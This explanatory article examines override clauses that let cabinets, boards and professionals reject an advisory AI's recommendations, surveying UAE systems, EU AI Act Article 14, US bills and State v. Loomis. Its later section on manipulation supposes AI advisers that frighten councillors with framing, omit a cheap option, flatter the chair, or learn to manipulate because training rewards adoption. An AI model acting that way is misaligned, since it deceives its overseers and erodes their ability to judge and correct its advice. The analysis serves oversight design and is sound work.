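# Override clauses for advisory AI: when and how a human body can reject its advice

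## What an override clause for an advisory AI is

An override clause is a written rule that lets a group of people reject an AI system's advice on their own authority. It sets out who may reject the advice, on what grounds, by what procedure and with what effect. It covers systems that recommend, forecast or analyse but have no formal power to decide. Governments, courts, hospitals and company boards now take advice from such systems, and the people who receive it are still responsible for the decision. They are usually allowed to reject the advice, but whether they can do so in practice is less certain, and this causes most of the difficulty with override clauses.

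### The United Arab Emirates' advisory system

On 20 June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, prime minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and ruler of Dubai, announced that the National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet from January 2026. It would also join the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal entities and government companies. According to his statement, printed in Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade*, the system is meant to support decisions, analyse them in real time, provide technical advice and make policies more efficient. The word "advisory" implies that the system has no vote, though the statement doesn't mention voting. Abu Dhabi Media Office's undated page *National Artificial Intelligence System* describes the membership in the present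 tense, which suggests that it has begun.

The Ministerial Development Council, renamed the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development in April 2026, is itself an advisory body. It reviews policies, legislation and strategies from federal entities and makes recommendations to the Cabinet, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*. The same AI analysis could therefore reach ministers twice, once directly and once within the human council's recommendation, where they might not recognise it as a machine's advice.

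On 2 September 2026 the Cabinet approved the Cabinet AI Advisor. Official announcements do not explain how it relates to the system of 2025. As Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* describes it, 32 specialised AI advisors assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject that comes before the Cabinet. They compare it with practice abroad and with national priorities, and make recommendations from an approved set of inputs and sources. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) adds that the system links new topics to past Cabinet decisions and presents a final recommendation on each subject. At the same meeting ministers approved a system for issuing Cabinet decisions with the Advisor's support, "within a governed framework". The announcement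 gives no details of the framework. Two weeks later the emirate of Abu Dhabi held the first meeting of its own Executive Council to use an agentic AI platform, as The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026) reported. (Agentic AI is software that carries out tasks of several steps with little supervision.)

There is no known published rule for rejecting the advice of any of these systems, but officials have published principles. Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's Secretary-General, told a Davos audience in January 2026 that AI may inform decisions while humans keep responsibility and authority, according to the UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026). She was speaking mainly about a system for drafting and updating legislation, not the Cabinet AI Advisor. The General Secretariat of the Cabinet (2025) had similarly promised that human legislators would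 approve and issue the regulations under that system. For the Advisor itself, the nearest equivalent is a set of comments by Emirati specialists in *Emirati experts* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM. They expected the Advisor not to replace ministers' judgement, and one of them, Sultan AlRaeesi, wanted it to come with clear frameworks for transparency, validation and accountability.

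These statements leave the decision to humans but don't specify whether a minister who rejects a recommendation must give reasons, who would record the rejection, or what the Cabinet would do next. The Cabinet may have internal procedures that answer these questions, and the "governed framework" may contain some of those procedures.

### The terms

The National Artificial Intelligence System is an *adviser*, an AI system that recommends, forecasts or analyses for a human body but has no formal power to decide. The Cabinet is the *deciding body*, the group of people who receive the advice and answer for the decision. An *override* is a decision to set aside the adviser's recommendation, and the override clause is the written rule that governs such decisions. The clause has to define how much a recommendation can be changed before the change counts as an override. Few people would use the term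 for a cabinet that amends a recommendation by moving its start date by a month, but a cabinet that removes the main measure has probably overridden the advice, even if it adopts the rest.

Setting advice aside can mean discarding it or reversing it. Suppose an adviser recommends that a hospital board close a small maternity ward. The board *discards* the advice if it gives the recommendation no weight and decides on other grounds, which might still lead it to close the ward. It *reverses* the advice if it does the opposite and commits to keeping the ward open. In either case the board needs a *fallback option*, which is what it does after rejecting the advice, such as running the ward for another year or asking its own staff for a fresh assessment.

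An override is *autonomous* when the body can make it without the consent of the adviser, its maker or its operator. UAE announcements use "autonomous" for AI systems that act without human intervention, but here the word describes the humans. If the hospital's contract required the supplier's agreement before the board could depart from a recommendation, the board could still override, but not autonomously. The same would be true if the board could not close a case in the software until the supplier entered a code. The board can consult the supplier and still override autonomously, as long as it can go ahead after the supplier objects.

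Proposals for override clauses most often give two grounds for rejection. One is *manipulation*, which is influence that bypasses a person's judgement instead of informing it. The other is *value conflict*, in which the aims behind the advice, or the weight given to each, conflict with what the body has a mandate to pursue or has chosen to pursue. A body can also reject advice it thinks is mistaken, as it would with a human consultant.

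### Vetoes, shutdowns and appeals

Much of what governments publish about human control of AI concerns systems that act, but vetoing an action differs from overriding advice. WAM's *The currency of the future is trust* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Omar Al Olama, the UAE's Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, described an "Agent Control Tower" to which every deployed government agent must connect. The tower logs each agent's actions, which humans and other agents audit. Al Olama also announced that no AI agent may make decisions that could affect a person's livelihood, according to Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026). Both measures limit what software may do. If an AI adviser recommended a cut to housing support and ministers adopted it, they would fully comply with the livelihood rule because humans made the decision. The rule would not help a minister who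 suspected that the recommendation was bad.

The two also differ in what happens when nobody does anything. An agent with permission to act goes ahead unless someone stops it, whereas a recommendation changes nothing until the body adopts it. This difference disappears if an organisation's software puts recommendations into effect after, say, 48 hours without objection. The adviser can then make decisions, whatever its title, and the body needs a veto. The UAE's new system for issuing Cabinet decisions could in principle work either way.

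Shutting a system down ends all its advice, good and bad, while an override sets aside one recommendation and leaves the system running. A shutdown also does not undo decisions the body has already made on the system's advice. A body may want both powers, but relying on shutdown alone would be unwise because people hesitate to switch off something they use every day over one doubtful recommendation.

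An appeal is a challenge to the body from someone affected by its decision, such as a person whose benefit the ministry has cut or whose ward the board has closed. It comes after the body has made the decision. At the same Dubai session as Al Olama, Mark-Alexandre Doumba, Gabon's digital economy minister, stated the underlying principle that when an AI agent harms a citizen, the institution that deployed it is responsible. An override comes earlier, from inside the body. If the adviser had recommended in the citizen's favour, she can appeal against the override itself.

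### How advice becomes binding in practice

The case for writing down a right to reject an AI's advice depends on the claim that advice can become binding in practice while remaining optional on paper, which could happen in several ways. If the advice stayed optional in practice, the right would seem redundant, just as a cabinet needs no clause to ignore a consultant's report.

Time pressure can make advice harder to reject. Sheikh Mohammed presented the Cabinet AI Advisor as a means to "faster and more accurate decisions". The government's strategy for agentic AI, approved in November 2026, aims to cut the time needed to carry out government operations and develop strategies by at least half, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). A finished recommendation can be accepted in minutes, but if it is rejected, someone must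 produce an alternative, and a timetable that allows only for acceptance leaves no time for that work.

Fear of blame also gives a cautious official a reason to follow the system's advice, even when she thinks it is wrong. If a minister follows the recommendation and the policy fails, she can point to the system's assessments, and responsibility spreads over its makers, its operators and her colleagues. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) warns in its guidance on AI agents that accountability becomes diffuse because many actors take part in an agent's life cycle. If the minister rejects the recommendation and her alternative fails, the file contains the advice she declined, with her name beside the refusal.

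The loss of in-house expertise takes effect more slowly. The Cabinet AI Advisor carries out financial, economic, social and environmental assessments, which civil servants and economists ordinarily do. If ministries stop doing that work themselves, after some years nobody there will be able to produce a rival estimate, and they will have little basis for using their formal right to disagree. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* describes a programme to train 80,000 federal employees in agentic AI. But an override requires staff who can assess a transport policy without AI tools, which is a different skill from using them.

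Finally, managers can penalise disagreement, sometimes without intending to. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* records that in April 2026 the UAE government announced it would judge ministers, directors general and entities on their ability to adopt agentic AI, their speed in implementing it and their mastery of the tools. These criteria measure adoption, not agreement with the AI's advice, so a minister could in principle score well while rejecting half of the advice she received, though she might reasonably doubt that her assessors would score her that way.

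All this establishes only that the incentives exist, not that they change behaviour. There is no public evidence that a UAE minister has felt unable to refuse a recommendation, and the argument from expertise in particular is a prediction. Still, a written clause addresses each of these pressures with little added burden. It can reserve time for an alternative, name the people entitled to refuse, protect them from penalties for refusing and require the organisation to maintain a working fallback. Some legislatures have already written such rights into law.

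A serious objection to listing grounds for an override is that a badly drafted clause could limit a body that may reject advice for any reason to just two grounds. A member who simply thought the adviser's forecast was wrong might then have to allege manipulation to be heard. The objection applies to clauses that make the listed grounds exhaustive. It is weaker against a clause that keeps the general freedom to reject advice and attaches special duties or protections to certain grounds.

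### False and missed overrides

A right to reject advice is valuable only if the body rejects the right advice. It can go wrong in two directions.

| | The body follows the advice | The body overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is sound** | Correct acceptance | False override: the body loses the benefit of good advice |
| **The advice should be rejected** | Missed override: bad advice becomes a decision | Correct override |

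The rows refer to the quality of the advice when the body received it, and the outcome is an imperfect guide to that. If an adviser correctly gives a flood defence a 90 per cent chance of holding, the town will still flood one time in ten, and ministers who followed the advice will not have made an error of the kind in the table. Nobody can observe what the rejected policy would have done after an override, or what the fallback would have done after an acceptance, so a body can repeat the same mistake for years without finding out.

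*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, and it leads to missed overrides. IMDA regards it as a growing concern as agents become more capable. Its guidance calls for human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and for regular audits of whether human oversight still works. Audits are more useful than approval checkpoints for an advisory AI. A cabinet already approves everything it adopts, so another approval step adds little, but an audit might reveal that ministers had accepted the last two hundred recommendations without a question.

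*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, and it produces false overrides. One body can show both tendencies. A hospital board might accept routine staffing recommendations with little scrutiny, then reject good advice on closing the maternity ward because that feels like a decision people should make. Researchers have measured how often people make each error, and the balance matters for drafting because a remedy for one can aggravate the other. A clause that requires written reasons for every override but none for acceptance will discourage casual rejection of good advice, but it will also give a tired committee another reason to agree with the machine.

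## Override rights already written into law

Legislators and judges have mostly written override rights for hospitals, employers and courts, not for governments. Four texts are the most useful models. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act and *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 judgment of the Wisconsin Supreme Court, have legal force, though Article 14's duties do not apply yet. The federal Right to Override Act and California's AB 2575 are bills that have not become law, but they protect the person who overrides in the most detail.

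| | AI Act, Article 14 | Right to Override Act (bill) | California AB 2575 (vetoed) | *State v. Loomis* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may override** | People whom the user organisation assigns to oversee a high-risk system | Health care professionals | Workers giving direct patient care | The sentencing judge |
| **Grounds** | None needed | Appropriate for the patient, or necessary to comply with the law | Professional judgement | None needed |
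| **Reasons owed** | None for an override | None | None | Yes, for the sentence |
| **Protection** | None specific to overriding | Ban on retaliation, limits on sharing data | Ban on retaliation "based solely on" the override | None in the ruling |
| **Review** | Regulators, of the system and its use | Joint committee, of policy; courts, of malpractice | Labor Commissioner, of retaliation; courts, of malpractice | Appeal courts, of the sentence |

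### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include those used for recruitment, education, migration management and biometric identification. Article 14(4), on human oversight, requires the provider (broadly, the company that develops the system) to supply it in a form that lets human overseers decide, "in any particular situation", not to use it or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The provider must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, especially where the system makes recommendations for people to decide on. These duties apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives providers some room to argue about how much they must do.

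Article 14 is therefore mainly a rule about how companies design products. Article 26 places the matching duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, which must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. A hospital that assigned a nurse to oversee a triage system but forbade her to depart from its rankings would probably breach that duty. Neither article forbids the hospital from passing her over for promotion after she departs from the rankings. The Act protects whistleblowers only when they report breaches of the Act, and an override isn't such a report.

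An overseer needs no particular grounds for an override and does not have to give written reasons. Article 86 of the Act instead entitles people to an explanation when a deployer makes a significant decision about them based on a high-risk system's output. If the overseer discards the output and decides on other grounds, the decision is arguably no longer based on it, and the deployer may not owe an explanation under that article. National regulators can investigate the system and how an organisation uses it, but they do not rule on whether a particular override was sensible. High-risk systems must log events automatically, but the Act does not generally require a record of each override.

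A right to reject an output is of limited use to someone who can't tell how the system produced it. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's software and compliance teams to turn the Act's requirements into questions for developers of hiring tools. They found that a developer that builds on another company's general-purpose model may be unable to get the technical information it needs. The employer using the tool may then struggle to oversee it meaningfully. They base their analysis on the law and a simplified example and leave empirical testing for later, so they identify a likely problem but don't measure how common it is.

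Providers and deployers do not have to meet these duties yet. The duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The 2027 date applies to the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and the 2028 date applies to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

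Even then, many AI advisers to governments will fall outside Article 14. The list of high-risk uses includes systems that help judges research and apply the law, but not general policy advice to a cabinet or a company board. An EU government that copied the UAE's Cabinet AI Advisor would probably have no duties under Article 14 unless the system also did something on the list, such as assessing people's eligibility for benefits.

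### The Right to Override Act

Senator Ed Markey introduced the *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997) in the U.S. Senate on 9 October 2025. The Senate referred it to its health committee the same day, and LegiScan's tracking page for the bill still showed no further action in late August 2026. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

It covers AI that supports clinical decisions, including older software built on clinical guidelines. Health care professionals, from hospital doctors to home health aides, would have the right to override the AI. The right would also extend to health insurance staff who decide whether to approve a treatment in advance, so they could reject a system's recommendation to refuse payment.

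The bill defines an override as "making a decision contrary to such output", which is narrower than setting advice aside. Suppose a doctor disregards a recommendation to discharge a patient, examines the patient afresh and then decides on discharge anyway. Under the bill, that would not be an override. This makes little difference to the doctor, since an employer is unlikely to punish a decision that matches the recommendation. It would matter more to a body that counted overrides to check its own independence, because it would record such a decision as an acceptance.

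Under a California bill, a professional could override AI advice if she judged at the time that doing so was appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law, including civil rights law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *AB 2575* (2026), contains an example that fits each ground. In one, a hospital's model recommended treating pneumonia patients with asthma as outpatients. Asthmatics in the data had died less often, but only because hospitals routinely gave them more intensive care. A doctor could reject that recommendation as inappropriate for the patient. In the other, a widely used tool rated Black patients as less likely to suffer poor health than equally at-risk white patients, because it predicted the cost of care rather than the need for it. A nurse could reject such a score both as inappropriate for the patient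 and to comply with civil rights law.

The words "at the time of the override" tie the test to what the professional believed when she decided, so an employer could not defend a punishment merely by showing that the machine turned out to be right. The bill also does not require professionals to give reasons, although they could send their employer feedback on outputs they often had to reject.

Employers would also have to adopt a policy that prohibits sharing override data about a named professional, or about a group so small that its members could be identified. Override data covers any record of following or departing from the system's outputs. The aim is presumably to stop managers from ranking staff by how often they disagree with the software. But the policy would also make it harder to find clinicians who accept every output, because records of agreement are protected too. How much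 harder depends on what counts as "sharing", which the bill does not define. Individual audits would become almost impossible if the term covers a report from the IT department to a supervisor, but they could continue if it covers only disclosure outside the organisation. In either case, employers could still review how well the system performs, and the ban would not apply in malpractice cases or when explaining a decision to a patient.

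Each employer would set up a committee with at least as many non-managers as managers and with members from any union that represents the staff. It would meet at least quarterly, review how the employer carries out its policies, and suggest improvements. The employer would have to consider the suggestions but could decline them. The committee would have no role in judging individual overrides.

The strongest part of the bill is its ban on retaliation, which covers dismissal and demotion as well as less visible penalties such as a worse schedule, a poor evaluation or a lost opportunity to travel. The Department of Labor could fine an employer up to $76,987 for each violation and up to $769,870 for repeat violations. A worker could also sue, and a court could award compensation for actual losses plus statutory damages of $5,000 to $20,000 for each reprisal over an override, or $10,000 to $100,000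 for each reprisal against a whistleblower.

These protections would not shield the professional from malpractice and negligence claims, which the bill expressly leaves in place when care involves an override. A doctor who rejected good advice without a sound reason could keep her job and still lose in court. This division seems reasonable, since the employer has an interest in compliance with the software it bought, while a malpractice court judges whether the care was competent. But the risk of a lawsuit would still give a cautious doctor some reason to agree with the software.

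### California's AB 2575

Assembly Member Liz Ortega introduced AB 2575 in February 2026, with the California Nurses Association and the California Labor Federation as sponsors. Hospitals, insurers and the California Medical Association, which represents physicians, opposed it, arguing that it would burden tools with a long record of safe use, such as medication alerts. Technology groups objected to a clause against replacing professional judgement, because image-screening software already does part of a radiologist's work.

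Ortega narrowed the bill several times in response. An early version required employers to tell staff that they could override an output, but the amendments of 18 June removed that requirement, as LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026) shows. The final version, which GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) reproduces, declares a state policy that workers giving direct patient care be free to use their professional judgement, and bans retaliation "based solely on the worker's override of, or reliance on," a system's output. It does not directly grant a right to override.

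Unlike the federal bill, the ban thus covered workers who followed the machine's advice as well as those who rejected it. A law that protects only overrides could lead staff to reject sound advice because they see disagreement as safer. The broader ban leaves a worker free to decide on the merits, at least as far as her employer is concerned.

The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* describes the bill as barring action against a worker who overrides "even when a patient is harmed". That is true of the override alone, but workers would still have had to meet the standard of care and follow their employer's written procedures, and an employer could have disciplined them for failing to. To stop employers from using those procedures to get round the ban, workers would not have had to follow any that required them to accept or defer to the system's output.

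The bill's most original provision concerned lawsuits. In US law, a defendant is not liable if a later event, called a superseding cause, breaks the link between the defendant's conduct and the harm. The maker of a faulty diagnostic system might argue that a nurse could have overridden it, and that her failure to do so was a superseding cause. AB 2575 would have denied that defence to anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the system. Defendants could still have argued that the nurse shared the fault, or that they had clearly warned about the system's limits. The provision addresses a general weakness of override rights, because people with the power to reject advice are easy to blame for accepting it. A company that sells an advisory AI to a government could make the same argument about ministers.

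The Assembly approved the bill by 48 votes to 15 in May. On 28 August the Senate voted 18 to 10 in favour, three short of the 21 votes needed to pass, according to LegiScan. The Senate agreed to reconsider and passed the bill on 31 August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 2575* (2026).

According to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a law firm's summary, Newsom praised the bill's aims but objected on two grounds. He thought the "solely" test impractical, and he doubted that the Labor Commissioner, who would have heard complaints, had the medical expertise to judge standards of care. The word "solely" was added in April as part of a package of amendments meant to satisfy the bill's critics, but the first objection is still fair. An employer who can show any second reason, such as a record of lateness, can answer a claim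 that it acted solely because of an override. For complaints to the Department of Labor, the federal bill avoids this problem by using the burdens of proof from an aviation whistleblower law. The worker must show that the override contributed to the punishment, and the employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same punishment without the override.

The second objection is harder to answer. The final text did not require the Commissioner to decide whether a worker had met the standard of care. But an employer would often say that it punished a nurse for poor care, not for the override, and that claim is hard to test without assessing the care. Any override clause that protects people from reprisals will therefore need a reviewer who understands the work.

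Newsom did sign a related bill, AB 1979, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Holland & Knight, health facilities and physicians must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider exercises independent clinical judgement whenever AI output informs care, and professional boards will enforce this requirement. California therefore requires independent judgement without the employment protection that AB 2575 would have given those who exercise it.

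### State v. Loomis

Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with driving the car in a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His sentencing report included results from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its measures, and the judge mentioned the rating when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge how the tool had weighed the facts about him because the company kept its method secret.

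The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but restricted how judges may use such scores. A judge may consider a score, for example when assessing whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, but it can't be the determinative factor. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must explain what other factors independently support the sentence. The court also required sentencing reports that include a score to carry written warnings, including that the method is secret and that the tool identifies high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.

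Unlike the other three texts, *Loomis* places the burden on the person who relies on the machine. A judge who uses the score must show that the sentence would stand without it, whereas ignoring the score requires only the ordinary justification for a sentence. A clause that demands reasons only for overrides does the opposite. From July 2027, another new law, SB 947, will impose a similar rule on California employers, who will need other evidence, such as a supervisor's review, before they discipline or dismiss someone based on software output.

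The case itself showed the weakness of this approach. The trial judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this. He may well have been right, but neither he nor the appeal court could check. A judge who has seen a "high risk" label can honestly find other reasons for a severe sentence in most criminal files. The ruling also doesn't protect a judge who departs from a score. Wisconsin elects its judges, and one who releases a "high risk" offender may have to answer to voters if the offender commits another crime.

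### What the four texts leave out

All four texts deal with individuals. Article 14 refers to natural persons, the two bills protect a professional or a worker, and a Wisconsin trial judge sentences alone. The committee in the federal bill is a group, but it only advises on policy. The fifth paragraph of Article 14 comes closest to a collective rule. It covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. With some exceptions for policing and border control, the deployer cannot act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, so either can block the action.

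In a cabinet, that rule would let any one minister reject the adviser's recommendation. Most boards and cabinets would presumably prefer to require a majority, but then a minister who distrusts the advice may lose the vote. She would need protection for dissenting, which a ban on retaliation for overrides does not provide. The federal bill's data rule would also work badly in these bodies. In a group of ten, almost any figures on overrides would identify individuals, and ministers are supposed to answer publicly for their decisions.

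None of the four texts makes suspected manipulation a ground for override. The AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques in a separate article, but that ban gives an overseer no additional power. An overseer could still reject advice she believed to be manipulative, since Article 14 requires no ground and the bills rely on professional judgement. The omission matters more for decisions already made. If a forecast is mistaken, the damage may be confined to that forecast, but evidence of manipulation would cast doubt on the adviser's other recommendations, including those the body has already adopted. None of the texts requires anyone to re-examine earlier decisions on that basis.

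Relying on personal judgement to trigger the right is also a problem because a successfully manipulated person would be satisfied with the advice and see no reason to override it. Article 14's provision on automation bias comes closest to addressing this, but it concerns the overseers' own habits, not attempts by the system to influence them.

Existing laws cover value conflict slightly better, because the tests "appropriate for the patient" and "civil rights law" both let a professional reject advice that serves the wrong aim. These tests work because medicine has standards of care that exist independently of any AI system. A cabinet has no comparable standard, because it largely chooses its own aims and can change them. It may also lack a fallback as dependable as a doctor's training.

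## What makes advice manipulative

An override clause that names manipulation as a ground for rejecting advice must define it, but there is no agreed definition. Philosophers, computer scientists and EU lawmakers have each tried to separate manipulation from honest persuasion. Their definitions give different results in ordinary cases, such as these four, in which a city council uses an AI adviser to decide what to do about an ageing bridge.

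- **The frightening forecast.** The adviser correctly estimates a 2 per cent chance each year that the bridge will fail. It reports this as an 18 per cent chance within ten years, which is the same risk if the danger stays constant, and opens with a description of a school bus falling into the river.
- **The missing option.** The adviser recommends replacing the bridge and lists two alternatives, strengthening it or closing it. It leaves out a ban on lorries, which would cost little and keep the bridge safe for another decade.
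- **The praise.** Before each recommendation the adviser compliments the chair on her grasp of engineering.
- **The unwelcome warning.** The adviser warns, accurately, that the new bridge most councillors promised at the last election will cost twice what they budgeted.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentional, hidden influence on someone's decision that exploits a weakness in how they decide. The influence is hidden if they aren't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting their decision. Persuasion and coercion are usually open. A persuader offers reasons that the other person can assess, and a coercer leaves them only one reasonable option.

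Under this definition, lying is manipulation, and a true statement can be too if it exploits a bias. An adviser might describe a very expensive bridge first so that the one it recommends seems cheap, a technique called anchoring. Susser and colleagues apply the same reasoning to nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented. A nutrition label informs people openly, so it isn't manipulative. Placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is, because it influences people without their noticing, though its benefits might still justify it.

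The main objection to defining manipulation as hidden influence is that people usually notice nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, yet still call them manipulative. Susser and colleagues reply that these are mostly failed attempts at hidden influence. That reply would cause trouble in an override clause, because a councillor who spots the adviser's flattery is best placed to object, but the flattery no longer counts as successful manipulation once she has spotted it. A clause based on this definition would have to cover attempts as well.

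Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, avoid part of the problem by defining AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that is hidden from her. The chair may hear every compliment and still not know that the adviser is trying to win her support for a particular bridge.

### Damage to reasoning

Many philosophers define manipulation by its effect on a person's reasoning. Robert Noggle surveys their accounts in *The Ethics of Manipulation*, a 2018 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that he revised in March 2026. Hardly anything counts as manipulation if it has to bypass reasoning altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. A definition that covers any non-rational influence is too broad, because it includes graphic warnings about smoking and dressing smartly for an interview.

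Accounts that treat manipulation as trickery offer a more useful standard. On these accounts, a manipulator tries to induce a faulty state of mind. A belief is faulty if it is false, an emotion is faulty if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention is faulty if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. The school bus example would then be manipulative only if it made councillors more afraid than the risk warrants, or distracted them from something more important.

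Supporters of these accounts disagree about whether the state of mind must be faulty in fact or only in the influencer's own opinion. The factual standard suits a council better because engineers can check how dangerous the bridge is, while establishing how much fear an AI system considers excessive is much harder.

Defining manipulation as trickery leaves out manipulation by pressure. In an example from medical ethics, a doctor, without deceiving his patient, makes clear that he will be upset if she refuses a drug, and she takes it to keep the peace. An AI adviser might similarly wear councillors down by bringing a rejected recommendation back to every meeting. Noggle's theory covers both trickery and pressure by treating manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, either a faulty state of mind or a choice against one's better judgement. Critics doubt that all pressure works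 by weakening people's resolve.

Other philosophers doubt that a complete definition is possible. Shlomo Cohen regards manipulation as a cluster of features, none of them necessary, with no sharp boundary. Anne Barnhill suggests identifying the particular feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether that kind of influence is a problem. Her approach is the most practical for an override clause, because a council can investigate an option missing from the advice without first defining manipulation.

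### Four features of manipulation by AI

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews definitions of manipulation that could apply to software whose designers never meant it to manipulate anyone. These definitions draw on incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

An AI system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. Suppose a supplier trains the bridge adviser with a reward based on how often councils adopt its recommendations. The adviser's wording affects councillors' confidence, which affects whether they adopt a recommendation. The adviser therefore has an incentive to change the councillors' state of mind, though limited ability or too little training may keep it from acting on that incentive.

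Carroll and colleagues say a system has *intent* behind a behaviour if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour will affect some objective. Intent in this sense doesn't imply consciousness. *Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues also discuss one definition of *harm* in which an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it.

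The paper doesn't combine the four features into a single definition, because each raises difficulties. Researchers have no agreed way to measure intent, and people may be wrong about what they noticed. Harm is the least suitable feature for an override clause. To show that the missing option harmed the council, a member would have to prove that a lorry ban was better than a new bridge, which is the policy question the council is trying to decide.

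### The legal test in the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has banned some manipulative AI practices since 2 February 2025. Unlike the oversight duties in Article 14, the ban isn't limited to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* confirm that it also covers general-purpose systems, so it could apply to an AI that advises a council on policy.

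The article, which RGPD's *Prohibited AI practices* reproduces, covers "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause someone significant harm. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that all these conditions must be met.

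"Purposefully" suggests that someone must intend the manipulation. But under the Commission's guidelines, which don't bind the courts, no human has to intend to deceive, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The guidelines also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotion as well as reason but explains the system's objectives and how it works.

This test is too narrow for an override clause. A high threshold makes sense for a ban, which can keep a product off the market, but a council rejecting one recommendation needs only a good reason not to rely on it. If manipulative advice led a council to overspend on a bridge, that might not count as significant harm to anyone. *Recital 29* of the Act also states that common and lawful practices in fields such as advertising are not in themselves manipulative, but a council expects its adviser to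 be more even-handed than buyers expect an advertisement to be. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan argues that wrongful manipulation breaks the terms of the relationship between the parties. A council can set those terms itself, for instance by requiring its adviser to present every feasible option.

### Persuasion, error, flattery and selective facts

An adviser can argue strongly for a new bridge without manipulating anyone, as long as councillors can see its reasons and assess them. If it misreads an inspection report and overstates the corrosion, the council has grounds to reject the advice as mistaken, but not as manipulative, because the error's likely effect on councillors played no part in producing it. Repeated errors that all favour construction would be more suspicious, but they might still come from skewed data, such as inspection records that cover only the worst bridges.

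Flattery is one form of sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to sacrifice accuracy to please users. Compliments that leave the advice unchanged are mostly an irritation. It is more serious if the adviser lowers its cost estimate because the chair wants the bridge, since the council then loses information it needs.

Users may like advice that distorts their judgement. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average. These users were consumers, and a council might be more critical. Still, a supplier that trains its AI adviser on councillors' satisfaction could reward the behaviour the override clause is meant to catch.

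A selection of true facts can mislead as effectively as a lie. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a friend about real, recent plane crashes to keep him from flying. Every summary leaves things out, so omission alone is weak evidence of manipulation. It is stronger evidence if the missing facts would have weakened the case for the recommendation.

In theory, unwelcome truth is the easiest of these to distinguish from manipulation. The cost warning makes the councillors better able to decide, however much they dislike it. But some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence on people as manipulation, a definition so broad that an angry council could use it to dismiss the warning. Carroll and colleagues object that almost any AI system in contact with people influences them, often usefully.

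### The council cases compared

The table applies the definitions to the four cases. It assumes that the adviser meets any requirement of intent.

| | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Trickery accounts | Four features (Carroll and colleagues) | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frightening forecast** | Yes, if councillors could not easily notice the framing | Yes, if it causes more fear than the risk warrants | Depends on covertness and harm | Only if significant harm is likely |
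| **Missing option** | Yes | Yes, if councillors think the list is complete | Possibly coercion instead | Only if significant harm is likely |
| **Praise** | Only if its purpose stays hidden | Only if it creates unwarranted trust | Incentive plausible, harm doubtful | Very unlikely |
| **Unwelcome warning** | No | No | No | No |

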